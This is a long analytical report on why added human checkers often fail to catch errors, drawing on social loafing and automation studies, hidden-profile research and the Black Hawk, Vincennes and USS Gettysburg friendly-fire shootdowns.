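A reliable machine can have a similar effect to a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others had watched a demonstration of a robot arm and believed it had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, then left out five of the last 24 defects.

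Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3. The robot's supposed inspection roughly doubled the share of defects students missed, from 16% to 34%.

Yet both groups searched nearly the whole surface of the boards, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. By the measure used in the chemical plant, the students with the robot were not loafing. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. This is only an inference from the missed defects, since the experiment did not measure attention directly.

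An assessor who relies on console logs or eye tracking could therefore miss the problem. An operator may open the raw radar return for every track but stop thinking about what it shows. The assessor also needs to test whether operators noticed the errors.

### How far this applies to trained crews

Most of these participants were students doing unfamiliar work for an hour or two, with no lives at stake. Karau and Williams's theory predicts less loafing among people who care about the result, belong to a close group and make distinct contributions, and members of a good watch team meet all three conditions. The experiments also prevented partners from talking, so they could not divide the work sensibly or ask whether somebody had checked.

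Other differences from the experiments could make loafing worse at sea. Onnasch says she expects a much greater loss of motivation on long shifts with routine work and little feedback (Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*). Experimental participants also know that someone is watching them. Watchstanders usually have several jobs at once, and Cymek found clear loafing by second inspectors when they had other tasks but not when inspection was their only task, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

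Some evidence comes from professionals, but little of it measures effort. Cymek cites interviews in which health workers said that double-checking medication could reduce each person's sense of responsibility, and that staff skipped checks under time pressure or deferred to senior colleagues. Studies have had mixed results on whether having a second radiologist read the same mammograms leads to more cancers being found. These studies did not record how hard each radiologist searched, so loafing is only one possible reason for the disappointing results. According to the magazine The Psychologist, researchers have also seen pilots scan a display without noticing errors, so training doesn't always prevent this.

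We think it is reasonable to expect some loafing in a trained crew during a quiet watch, and to measure it before assuming a figure. The 25% loss shouldn't be used as a known constant in calculations for a warship.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone. An AWACS aircraft, an airborne radar and control station, was flying in Turkish airspace with a crew whose job included preventing such mistakes.

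GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes how the people aboard divided the work.

| Position on the AWACS aircraft | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Mission crew commander | The whole AWACS mission |
| Senior director | Supervising the controllers |
| Enroute controller | The operation's aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone |
| No-fly zone controller | The operation's aircraft inside the zone |
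| Air surveillance officer | Supervising the technicians who identified and monitored aircraft outside the operation |
| Airborne command element | Representing the air commander, with authority to stop fighters from engaging |

The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu and were heading east into the zone, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots' job was to search the zone before other aircraft entered, so they had reason to think no friendly aircraft would be there. They twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS crew. The crew had access to electronic information showing friendly aircraft nearby, but nobody told the pilots about the helicopters. The helicopter crews couldn't correct the mistake because they were on a different radio frequency.

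In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, counting each operator as a separate check would have given the F-15 pilots half a dozen safeguards on the AWACS aircraft. Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the AWACS crew's inaction partly to diffusion of responsibility. The GAO review partly supports this, because the crew knew about the helicopters. Ignorance of the flight therefore can't fully explain their inaction, and several people could have assumed that a colleague would warn the fighters.

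But the people with access to the electronic information may not have been looking at it when the pilots called. If nobody was, the failure at that moment was inattention. The division of work may also have left a gap, because the controllers were responsible for the operation's own aircraft and the surveillance technicians for everyone else's. Each group could have thought the other was responsible for two helicopters that the controllers knew as friendly and the pilots reported as unknown. That would differ somewhat from bystanders leaving a shared duty to others, because neither group would have thought the duty was its own.

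The Air Force's accident investigation board blamed a chain of events that also included unclear guidance, poor integration of Army helicopters with Air Force operations, and the pilots' misidentification. Within a day of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders, so pilots could learn about helicopter flights even if nobody aboard the AWACS aircraft mentioned them.

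People did not agree on who could have stopped the engagement. A senior commander testified that the airborne command element had no authority to make decisions about such encounters. GAO found that the operation's orders did give the element authority to stop fighters from engaging. About a week before the engagement, an airborne command element had told F-15 pilots to break off from an Iraqi aircraft because it feared a trap, and the pilots had initially ignored the instruction. The director of operations then reminded fighter pilots to report to the command element, but the two pilots in the 14 April engagement did not.

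The two F-15 pilots were also a pair of observers. Each flew past the helicopters once, but probably too fast, too high and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell the lead pilot that. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter, and the wingman shot down the other at his direction.

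## Checking whether operators judge separately and speak up

The wingman over northern Iraq kept his doubt to himself. Other people fail as checks earlier, because they hear a colleague's opinion before forming their own. An assessor therefore needs to know what each operator can see, when operators hear one another's opinions, and whether a doubt reaches someone who can act on it.

### Simulated groups that talk too early

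In *The social organization of distributed cognition*, Hutchins (1991) used computer simulations to explore the effect of talking within a group. He later included these simulations in *Cognition in the Wild*. Hutchins argues that a group can have properties that nobody could predict from its members alone, and that these properties depend on how the group is organized.

Each simulated person is a small network of units, each standing for one hypothesis about the situation. A unit's activation measures how strongly the person currently accepts that hypothesis. Links are positive between hypotheses that support each other and negative between those that conflict. The program repeatedly adjusts each unit's activation according to the evidence and the signals from linked units, until the activations stop changing. By then the simulated person has accepted one set of hypotheses that fit together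 and rejected those that conflict with it.

A network that already leans toward one interpretation tends to fit new evidence to it, which is a simple form of confirmation bias. If the networks can't communicate, each one's interpretation depends on its links, the evidence it receives and its starting activation, so networks that differ in any of these can disagree.

Hutchins then let the networks influence one another by linking units that stand for the same hypothesis. He could vary which networks were linked, which hypotheses they communicated about, how strong the links were and when communication began. When the links were strong from the start, the networks tended to move together to one interpretation, including some that would have settled on another alone. In that case, the group had a stronger confirmation bias than its members. Weaker or later communication gave each network time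 to settle by itself, so the group explored more than one interpretation.

A much simpler invented version, using the five operators who see a friendly fighter labeled as a missile, shows why timing matters. Each operator has a lean between −1 (sure that the track is friendly) and +1 (sure that it is a missile). At each step,

new lean = 1.5 × old lean + evidence + *k* × average lean of the other four

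and any result beyond −1 or +1 stops there. Multiplying by 1.5 makes a lean strengthen itself, and *k* is the influence of colleagues. Everyone starts at +0.2 because of the label. Four operators have no other evidence. Red Crown has the flight schedule, which adds −0.15 at every step.

| When the operators start talking | Influence (*k*) | What Red Crown concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Friendly |
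| Immediately | 0.2 | Missile |
| After three steps | 0.2 | Missile |
| After four steps | 0.2 | Friendly |
| After seven steps | 0.2 | Friendly |
| After seven steps | 0.8 | Missile |

Red Crown has the same schedule in every row. If he talks to the others right away, their agreement outweighs it before he has made up his mind. After four steps alone, he is sure enough to hold out, though much stronger pressure can still change his mind. If the label had given him a starting lean of +0.4, he would have concluded "missile" even without talking to anyone.

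The other four conclude "missile" in every row, so judging separately gives the crew a disagreement to investigate but does not settle it. A majority vote would go four to one against the only person with a schedule. Hutchins makes the related point that a vote gives one fixed result for the views people hold at that moment, whereas further discussion could lead the same group to different conclusions.

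### What the model assumes about people

The simulated networks influence each other's beliefs without giving reasons. A real Red Crown can tell the others that a fighter is due, and they can ask him for its expected position. The operators can also get new evidence, such as another IFF reply, whereas a network only receives what the programmer supplies. The model can represent rank as a stronger link, but it can't represent an operator who is sure the label is wrong and is afraid to say so.

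Hutchins's simulations show that early communication can suppress an alternative. But because he chose the link strengths instead of measuring them in a crew, the simulations don't show how often this happens or how many seconds of separate judgment would prevent it. The crew may also have little time to wait if a missile could be on its way. The model gives assessors a reason to record when each operator formed a view, since two crews with the same people and evidence could reach different conclusions.

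### Facts that only one person knows

Red Crown's separate judgment helps only if the others hear what it is based on. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked four-person groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups, every student read full descriptions, which favored one candidate. In others, the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only some of this candidate's merits, and a rival looked better on each student's sheet. Together, the four students still had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

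With full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. With the information divided, only 18% did.

The five operators could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose they all know three facts that suggest a missile: the label, the track's course toward the ship, and a recent warning of an attack. Only Red Crown knows that a fighter is due. The identification supervisor has had one faint IFF reply, the anti-air warfare coordinator has noticed that the object is slow for a missile, and the tactical action officer has heard a lookout mention lights. Each of these four has three signs of a missile and one of a fighter, but together they have four signs of a fighter and still only three of a missile.

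Discussion tends to bring out the facts that everybody already knows, partly because more people can mention them. If each of the five operators has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, the chance that somebody mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance is 30% for a fact that only one operator knows, and under 1% for all four signs of a fighter if each sign is known to only one operator.

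Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles from 25 years of research. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

But telling a crew to report everything will not fully undo an early commitment to the label. *Beyond group level*, a set of experiments on what happens after people have heard all the information, concludes that individual preferences are an obstacle separate from group-level problems such as poor sharing, and that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged all the relevant information and had no coordination losses. People judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they already favor.

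Repetition can make it even harder for people to change their minds. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch from a worse choice to a better one when the group did not repeat the information everyone shared. Five people reading the same hostile label aloud could similarly make it harder to reconsider, although none of them would add evidence.

One way to counter this is to assign someone to argue against the favored choice. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction. The benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when a crew would need it most. The paper recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

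Most of these experiments gave strangers a puzzle they could solve by combining the facts they held. A watch team has an advantage over strangers because it knows that Red Crown keeps the schedule. But the label may be right and the operators' scattered doubts wrong, so a crew that learns to look for objections will sometimes delay a justified shot.

### When the leader's weighting makes a member useful

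In a combat information center, one officer decides and the others advise. In *Decision Making Teams*, a review of US military research, Barrett (1993) calls the advisers' separate specialties "distributed expertise." The leader of such a team has to both listen to all the specialists and know how good each one's advice is.

*Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1995) proposed three main measures of how well a team of this kind will do. *Team informity* is how much of the relevant information its members have. *Staff validity* is how well their recommendations predict the correct decision. *Hierarchical sensitivity* is how well the leader weights those recommendations.

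In a naval simulation used to test the multilevel theory of team decision making, specialists at separate stations judged aircraft from features such as speed, altitude, size and IFF. They sent recommendations to a leader, who chose a response ranging from ignoring the aircraft to firing on it. A follow-up study, *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998), put 380 people into 95 four-person teams. The theory's measures accounted for over half of the variation in the teams' accuracy.

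That figure is not very surprising, because a team with good advice and a leader who weights it well will almost inevitably make good decisions. It does show that headcount is a poor guide to accuracy, since all 95 teams had four members and their accuracy still varied. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* reduces the list to the quality of the members' advice and the leader's weighting of it, and tests this with a computer model called Team-Soar.

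Some arithmetic shows when an added adviser is worth having. Suppose a leader relies on one adviser whose ratings on the response scale are typically off by one point (a standard deviation of 1). A second adviser joins, whose ratings are typically off by three points, with unrelated errors. If the leader gives the newcomer a share *w* of the weight, the variance of the combined rating is

(1 − *w*)² × 1 + *w*² × 9

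With equal weights, the variance is 2.5, compared with 1 for the first adviser alone, so the leader would do better without the newcomer. The best weight for the newcomer is 10%, which reduces the variance to 0.9. Any weight above 20% makes the result worse than having no second adviser.

The newcomer's value also depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of one-third, the formula becomes 1 + 8*w*², and giving any weight to the less accurate newcomer makes the rating worse.

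These weights are averages over many decisions, so a leader who gets them right can still misjudge a particular track. Red Crown's opinion should count for far more than usual when he has just heard the returning pilot, so the captain has to ask what Red Crown is basing it on this time. Real crews also get few chances to learn good weights, because they seldom find out which of their hostile labels were wrong.

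### How the F-14 report spread through the Vincennes CIC

The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is an unusually well-documented case of a crew settling on one interpretation. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the cruiser's data tapes with the testimony of the people in its combat information center. About seven minutes passed between when the radar first detected the airliner and when the missiles hit it. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible air threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout.

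The identification supervisor did have a source outside the shared picture. When the track first appeared, he looked it up in the airline schedule at his console, but the airliner had taken off 27 minutes behind schedule. He then saw what seemed to be a military IFF reply and reported a possible F-14 to all stations over an internal voice circuit.

That circuit was meant for the captain and a handful of coordinators, but several other operators had connected to it. Many of the crew therefore heard "F-14" within a minute or so of the first military reply, before they had much chance to form their own view. The circuit was also so busy that people struggled to get information across.

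The tactical information coordinator did check by challenging the aircraft again, but he got only the ordinary kind of reply, which any aircraft can give. That did not confirm an F-14, yet in the same minute he reported one over another circuit, and another watchstander labeled the track an F-14 on the large screen. One aircraft controller later recalled seeing the military reply on his own console, although the data tapes contain no such reply for that track.

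Several of the crew, including the captain's main adviser on air threats, believed that a second source, the ship's signals intelligence room, had also reported F-14s. The operator there denied it. Fogarty thought the room had probably given the first alert, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, pointed to the denial. If the denial is accurate, they were counting one operator's mistake as two pieces of evidence.

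### Altitudes on tape and altitudes from memory

Crew members included the aircraft's altitude in the warnings they broadcast to it. Tapes of those radio frequencies show that the altitudes were correct and rose with each warning, from 7,000 feet to 9,000 and then 10,000. The table compares the ship's recorded data with these broadcasts and with what operators later told investigators.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | What the crew broadcast or later recalled |
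|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 7,000 feet | Broadcast: 7,000 feet |
| 25 | 8,400 feet | Air tracker recalled 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet | Broadcast: 10,000 feet. Missile systems supervisor recalled a descent |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | Aircraft controller recalled 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | Radar systems controller recalled hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | Tactical information coordinator recalled 10,000 feet and falling. Air tracker recalled 7,800 feet |

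The operator who broadcast on the civilian distress frequency remembered seeing the aircraft at 10,500 feet, and then down at 7,800 feet by the time he was ready to give the final warning. According to the tapes, it did not descend through 7,800 feet until after the missiles had hit it.

At least four people gave investigators an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that one of them, the air controller supervisor, was remembering the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell into the sea. The others may have seen the same thing, or picked up the number from colleagues before the interviews began three days later. The number also appeared in the ship's message that day. Admiral Crowe's first public account had the aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The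 witnesses' agreement was very weak evidence, because they could have got the same wrong number in so many ways.

The radar systems controller is the clearest case of a supporter who did not provide a separate check. His console did not display altitude, so anything he knew about a descent came from what someone else said.

### The officer who said "possible COMAIR"

About three minutes before the captain turned the firing key, an officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told the captain and the air threat adviser "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to show that he had heard.

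The timeline does not show the captain asking why the officer thought so or ordering anyone to look into it. The officer had good evidence, but the report mentions only his conclusion, so the captain may never have learned that it was based on a climb. If he had, the later reports of a descent would have contradicted something he already knew, and somebody might have checked a console to see which was right.

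The captain had permission to engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because it was giving off none of the emissions expected of a fighter. By the time it came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

By then, the tactical information coordinator was using every gap on the circuit to report the aircraft's approach, because he feared his seniors would forget it during the gun battle. By the end, he was reportedly shouting. The captain heard a doubt raised only once, but he heard the opposing view many times, mostly from the coordinator.

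The captain relied on his air threat adviser, whom he considered his best officer in air defense, and the adviser relied on the coordinator. The adviser later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything," because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Crist wrote that a glance at the console in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing. Both men trusted people according to their past reliability, which is sensible on average, but neither asked what the latest report was based on.

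Several other people had to act before the ship could fire a missile. The missile systems supervisor pressed one button more than 20 times while he waited for the anti-air warfare coordinator, who was pressing the wrong buttons, to authorize the shot. He then asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and the coordinator did. This exchange confirmed that the captain wanted the track engaged but did not check what the track was.

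### Failures of information, reading and response

The false F-14 report misinformed everyone who heard it. The large screens also could not show altitude, and they drew a 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner three or four miles off center looked out of place.

The reports of a descent were reading errors. The other two failures were in how people responded. No one answered the "possible COMAIR" call, and the adviser decided to pass on the descent reports without looking at his console.

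Barrett summarizes a scheme by another researcher, Duffy, in which teams can misinterpret content, be swayed by colleagues, or make structural errors, which come from how the team is organized. The captain had changed his watch organization for the Persian Gulf and put his best air defense officer in the seat beside him. A less experienced officer took over as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator and, in Fogarty's view, acted largely as a console operator. The senior officer also had to talk on a radio circuit to headquarters, which made it harder for him to assess the track independently. Crist concluded that the inexperienced replacement had in effect removed a double check. A chart of the new arrangement would not have shown this loss of oversight.

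Analysts disagree about why anyone reported a descent. Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a stressed person who is sure of the situation unconsciously distorts data to fit it. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have called out falling distances that listeners took for altitudes, or might have confused the two on his console. The investigation's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal one he was using, so nobody can check what he said on it.

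Cox's later account, in which the airliner's old track number by then belonged to a US Navy jet, offers a third explanation. The report partly supports it. One operator selected the old number for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. The similar speeds are suggestive, but the selection was brief, and Fogarty concluded that tracks had not been mixed up on the data link. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had selected on their consoles.

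They also disagree about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted no differently if nobody had said "F-14," because the track would have stayed an assumed enemy. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Crist's view of the descent seems more plausible, since a climbing aircraft would have fitted the one objection the captain had heard. But the aircraft was still approaching and not answering, and no one can say what the captain would have done.

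The authorities also disagreed on blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that a Commander Lustig had not adequately verified the information he passed to the captain. Another released copy of the report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a memo telling Crist to withdraw an administrative censure of someone whose name is illegible or blacked out.

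### What to ask about a crew

Recordings of the internal voice circuits can show who spoke first. To find out what the others had concluded by then, assessors can have each operator privately enter a verdict on a track, with the time, during an exercise. If most verdicts come just after the first announcement and agree with it, the crew has given the assessor only one independent opinion.

The assessor can ask each person who supported a report what he himself had looked at, then compare the answer with what his console could display. It is better to ask each person separately and soon after the exercise, before the crew has talked it over and agreed on a number.

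Under the Vincennes's standing orders, only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons. A rule about who may fire does not establish whether a junior operator may stop a shot, or what he should say to stop it. The deck crews that Rochlin and colleagues studied knew that they could stop flight operations and what to say. An assessor can ask five watchstanders separately how they would stop a shot and check whether their answers match.

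The assessor should find the most recent time that someone questioned a label and establish who heard the objection, whether anyone asked for the reason, what they looked up, and how long it took. If the only response was a raised hand, the crew has a problem that adding another operator will not fix. If nobody can remember an objection, the assessor should consider planting a wrong label to see whether anyone objects.

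## Applying the checks to the USS Gettysburg shootdown of December 2024

A real incident closely resembles the invented case in which five operators see a returning fighter labeled as a missile. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed another.

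Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's 152-page command investigation. Air Force Times reports that the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions before releasing it in December 2025. Journalists quoted the rest at length, and those quotations deserve more weight than earlier accounts, which relied on unnamed sources.

### Events and clock times

Gettysburg ran air defense for the carrier's strike group, but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refueling ships had also cut the group's planned ten-day training voyage to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that evening's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Members of its watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes or the plan for the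 aircraft's return.

The times in the table are in Zulu time (Coordinated Universal Time) and come from the investigation, as reported by Air Force Times. The Aviationist also reports the watch change and the helicopter landing, but without exact times.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its planned strikes |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
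| After the strikes | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the group |
| As the jets return | Gettysburg's watch team changes over, and a helicopter lands on the ship |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires two missiles. The strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks, and someone calls "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

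Yemen is three hours ahead of Zulu time, so Gettysburg fired the missiles at about 2:25 a.m. local time on 22 December. This explains why the Navy dates the shootdown to 22 December while the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* dates it to the 21st. The local times in other accounts fit less well. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts it shortly before 2 a.m., and Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* puts it at around 3 a.m. Both times are probably approximate, or the ships kept a different time zone. The choice of time zone does not affect the intervals between events.

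Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, so the evening's long outage cannot explain the shootdown by itself. But investigators found that the link had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and its return may have led people to think it was working properly.

### Faults that removed evidence from every console

The Aviationist describes several equipment faults, although it also writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. The investigation, as quoted by TWZ, lists deficiencies in the cruiser's IFF and in the Link 16 messages that carry a friendly aircraft's position and identity. Those two systems should have been the crew's most direct way to identify the jets as American.

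The IFF faults were intermittent. Watchstanders described old replies that stayed on the screen, replies in the newest encrypted mode that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network that pools ships' raw radar measurements.

Two radars that might have helped were also limited. Gettysburg had to reduce the coverage of its main radar for the helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the E-2D aircraft overhead had problems. TWZ's account doesn't make clear how well either radar could detect the two jets.

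A second Aegis ship might not have been much of a check either, because another crew using the same software could have lost the same IFF replies. Navy officials told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation on Station HYPO in early 2025, before the investigation came out. He wrote that a single program aboard Gettysburg was delaying IFF replies, the jets' own position reports, and reports from the operator who identifies aircraft by their radar emissions. The Navy has not confirmed this, although the deficiencies it listed overlap with the first two.

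If Eyer is right, three apparently separate sources had a common point of failure. Suppose each source is unavailable 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, a ship loses all three 0.1% of the time. If half of each source's failures come from one program that blocks all three at once, the ship loses all three at least 5% of the time, which is at least 50 times as often.

Eyer also describes an automatic safeguard. Before any missile launch, the system challenges the target by IFF, and it will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid encrypted reply. This protects against an operator who misreads or ignores a reply, but not against a reply that never reaches the system, which is the same failure that had already misled the crew.

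He is less convincing on the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which he says was down that night and would have identified the jet independently of every other system. That network identifies aircraft partly from IFF replies. It could still have helped by supplying replies that other ships received, provided those ships didn't have the same fault.

### How "unknown" became "missile"

The faults left the crew without evidence that the jets were friendly, but they don't fully explain the mistake. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown." The watch team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. In the five-operator example, the display itself shows the word "missile," so the Gettysburg crew had more room for doubt than those operators.

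They also had reasons to expect a missile. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official as saying that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. Eyer adds that ships under that level of alert are supposed to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under such a rule, labeling a contact "unknown" is close to ordering the ship to fire on it, and a missing reply can do as much harm as a wrong label.

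The crew could have allowed for the missing replies if they had known about the IFF fault. But the new watch did not know about it, according to The Washington Times (2025), and TWZ reports that information about failing systems had not properly reached senior officers. Many sailors knew that the ship's IFF often failed, as they later told investigators, but those on duty apparently did not know that it was failing then.

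As a rough illustration, suppose that before looking at IFF, an operator thinks there is a 25% chance that an approaching object is a missile. If IFF works and only 2% of friendly jets fail to show a reply, a missing reply raises that chance to about 94%. If the operator knows the system is losing 80% of friendly replies, the chance rises only to about 29%. Five operators who wrongly believe that IFF is working will all reach 94%, and each will think the others' reasoning confirms his own.

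The flight schedule should have been another source of doubt, because the equipment faults did not affect it. But the air wing's air defense briefing had not reached every unit, and the reassignment of strike jets changed who would be flying and when. Observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, which would have made any remaining object look hostile, however good the radar was.

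Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him. He called his superiors to voice concern about it, but his objection did not lead to a reliable count of which jets were still in the air.

Of the sources the five hypothetical operators had, the ship's own radar may have been the best one available to Gettysburg's crew, because it was working again shortly before the ship fired. The published accounts do not show whether anyone used the objects' speed and height to question the identification.

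### Who noticed, who spoke and who could stop the firing

Most of the people who reportedly recognized the jets come from Eyer's account, so the table keeps his claims apart from the investigation's.

| Person | What they knew | What they did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator on Gettysburg | Had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing | Did not stop the engagement | Eyer, unconfirmed |
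| Another operator on Gettysburg | Recognized the jet from its radar emissions | Apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer held up the report | Eyer, unconfirmed |
| Someone on the carrier | Knew that the jet was friendly | Said so on the air defense circuit, but did not persist | Eyer, unconfirmed |
| The strike group's lawyer | Saw friendly tracks where others had identified a missile | Noticed at 11:25 p.m. | Investigation |
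| The battle watch captain | Received the first report of an engagement at 11:25 p.m. | Gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes | Investigation |

The lawyer's observation is important because a military lawyer on the staff would not normally be expected to check tracks. Friendly tracks appear in blue, so at least one display in the strike group showed some sign that the object was American. Air Force Times does not specify whether the blue tracks had been there for some time or had just appeared. If they were there before the launch, someone at that screen could have prevented it.

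Eyer's first operator would have had even better evidence, the jet's earlier friendly reply. By Eyer's account, the ship lost sight of the jet when it reduced its radar coverage, then detected the jet again and identified it as a missile. The friendly reply did not carry over to the new detection, so the operator would have had to connect the two and speak up. A colleague who started watching after the radar came back would not have seen the earlier reply.

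Gettysburg's captain could fire without asking permission, but the strike group's admiral or his battle watch captain could overrule him, an arrangement naval officers call command by negation. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

Command by negation works only if the senior officer intervenes quickly. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so a cease-fire order after almost five minutes came too late for either jet. Someone had to object before the first launch to save the first jet. A very prompt order might have prevented the second launch, and it would also have protected a third friendly aircraft that, according to Business Insider, the cruiser targeted but did not fire at.

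TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. It is unclear whether anyone aboard Gettysburg realized the mistake in time to act. AP reports that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. The targeted jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone intervened. If the ship did stop the missile, someone aboard corrected the error faster than the strike group's staff did.

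### Two findings about the same people

Investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team could not help him regain it. They also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not apply forceful backup. These findings seem to conflict, since a team with enough information should have been able to help.

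The simplest way to reconcile them is to read them as describing different groups. The first concerns the room around the captain, where several sources had failed. The second covers the whole strike group, including people on the carrier who were expecting the jets to land. On this reading, people on another ship had the knowledge missing from that room, much as the AWACS crew in 1994 knew about the helicopters that the F-15 pilots could not identify.

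That reading is probably incomplete. Investigators also faulted the proficiency of the cruiser's own watchstanders, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that people throughout the chain of command failed to spot warning signs or voice concerns. Some of Gettysburg's crew may therefore have had useful evidence without understanding it. An operator who sees an odd reply but hasn't learned to recognize the fault can't help the captain much.

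"Enough information" may also describe what the group knew in total. Investigators assembled the evidence afterwards, when they knew which jets were in the air. On the night, one person may have known the return plan, another the IFF fault and another the jet's emissions, with none of them sure enough to interrupt. The finding supports the claim that better communication could have prevented the shootdown, but doesn't establish that any particular silent watchstander knew the jet was friendly.

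Someone who recognizes the jet must also speak up and persuade the captain in time. Suppose, for illustration, that three people outside the CIC each have a 60% chance of recognizing it. If recognition were enough, the chance that at least one of them would save the jet would be about 94%. But if those who recognize it speak up only half the time, and a third of their calls reach the captain and persuade him in time, each person has a 10% chance of stopping the shot, and the three together have a 27% chance.

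The shootdown is therefore a poor example of one bad display misleading everyone. Shared equipment faults deprived the whole CIC of evidence, so the number of consoles there hardly mattered. But people elsewhere had information that could have corrected the error, and the display did not cause the false belief that every jet had landed. Even a perfect crew on Gettysburg would have had a harder job than usual, but the investigation clearly found that the strike group could still have prevented the shots.

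### Automation bias, loafing and fatigue

AP reports that the investigation largely faulted the CIC's sailors as poorly trained and too reliant on technology. Breaking Defense reports that people trusted the ship's information too much. These accounts are consistent with automation bias, but relying on IFF is not in itself a bias. Operators are supposed to use it, and these operators had not heard that it was broken.

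The error would be automation bias if the operators had other evidence available and stopped looking because the system showed no friendly aircraft. This is plausible, since the Washington Times quotes the investigation as finding "multiple data points" that should have indicated friendly jets. To establish it, investigators would need to know which data each operator had available, what he looked at and when. The public findings do not include these details.

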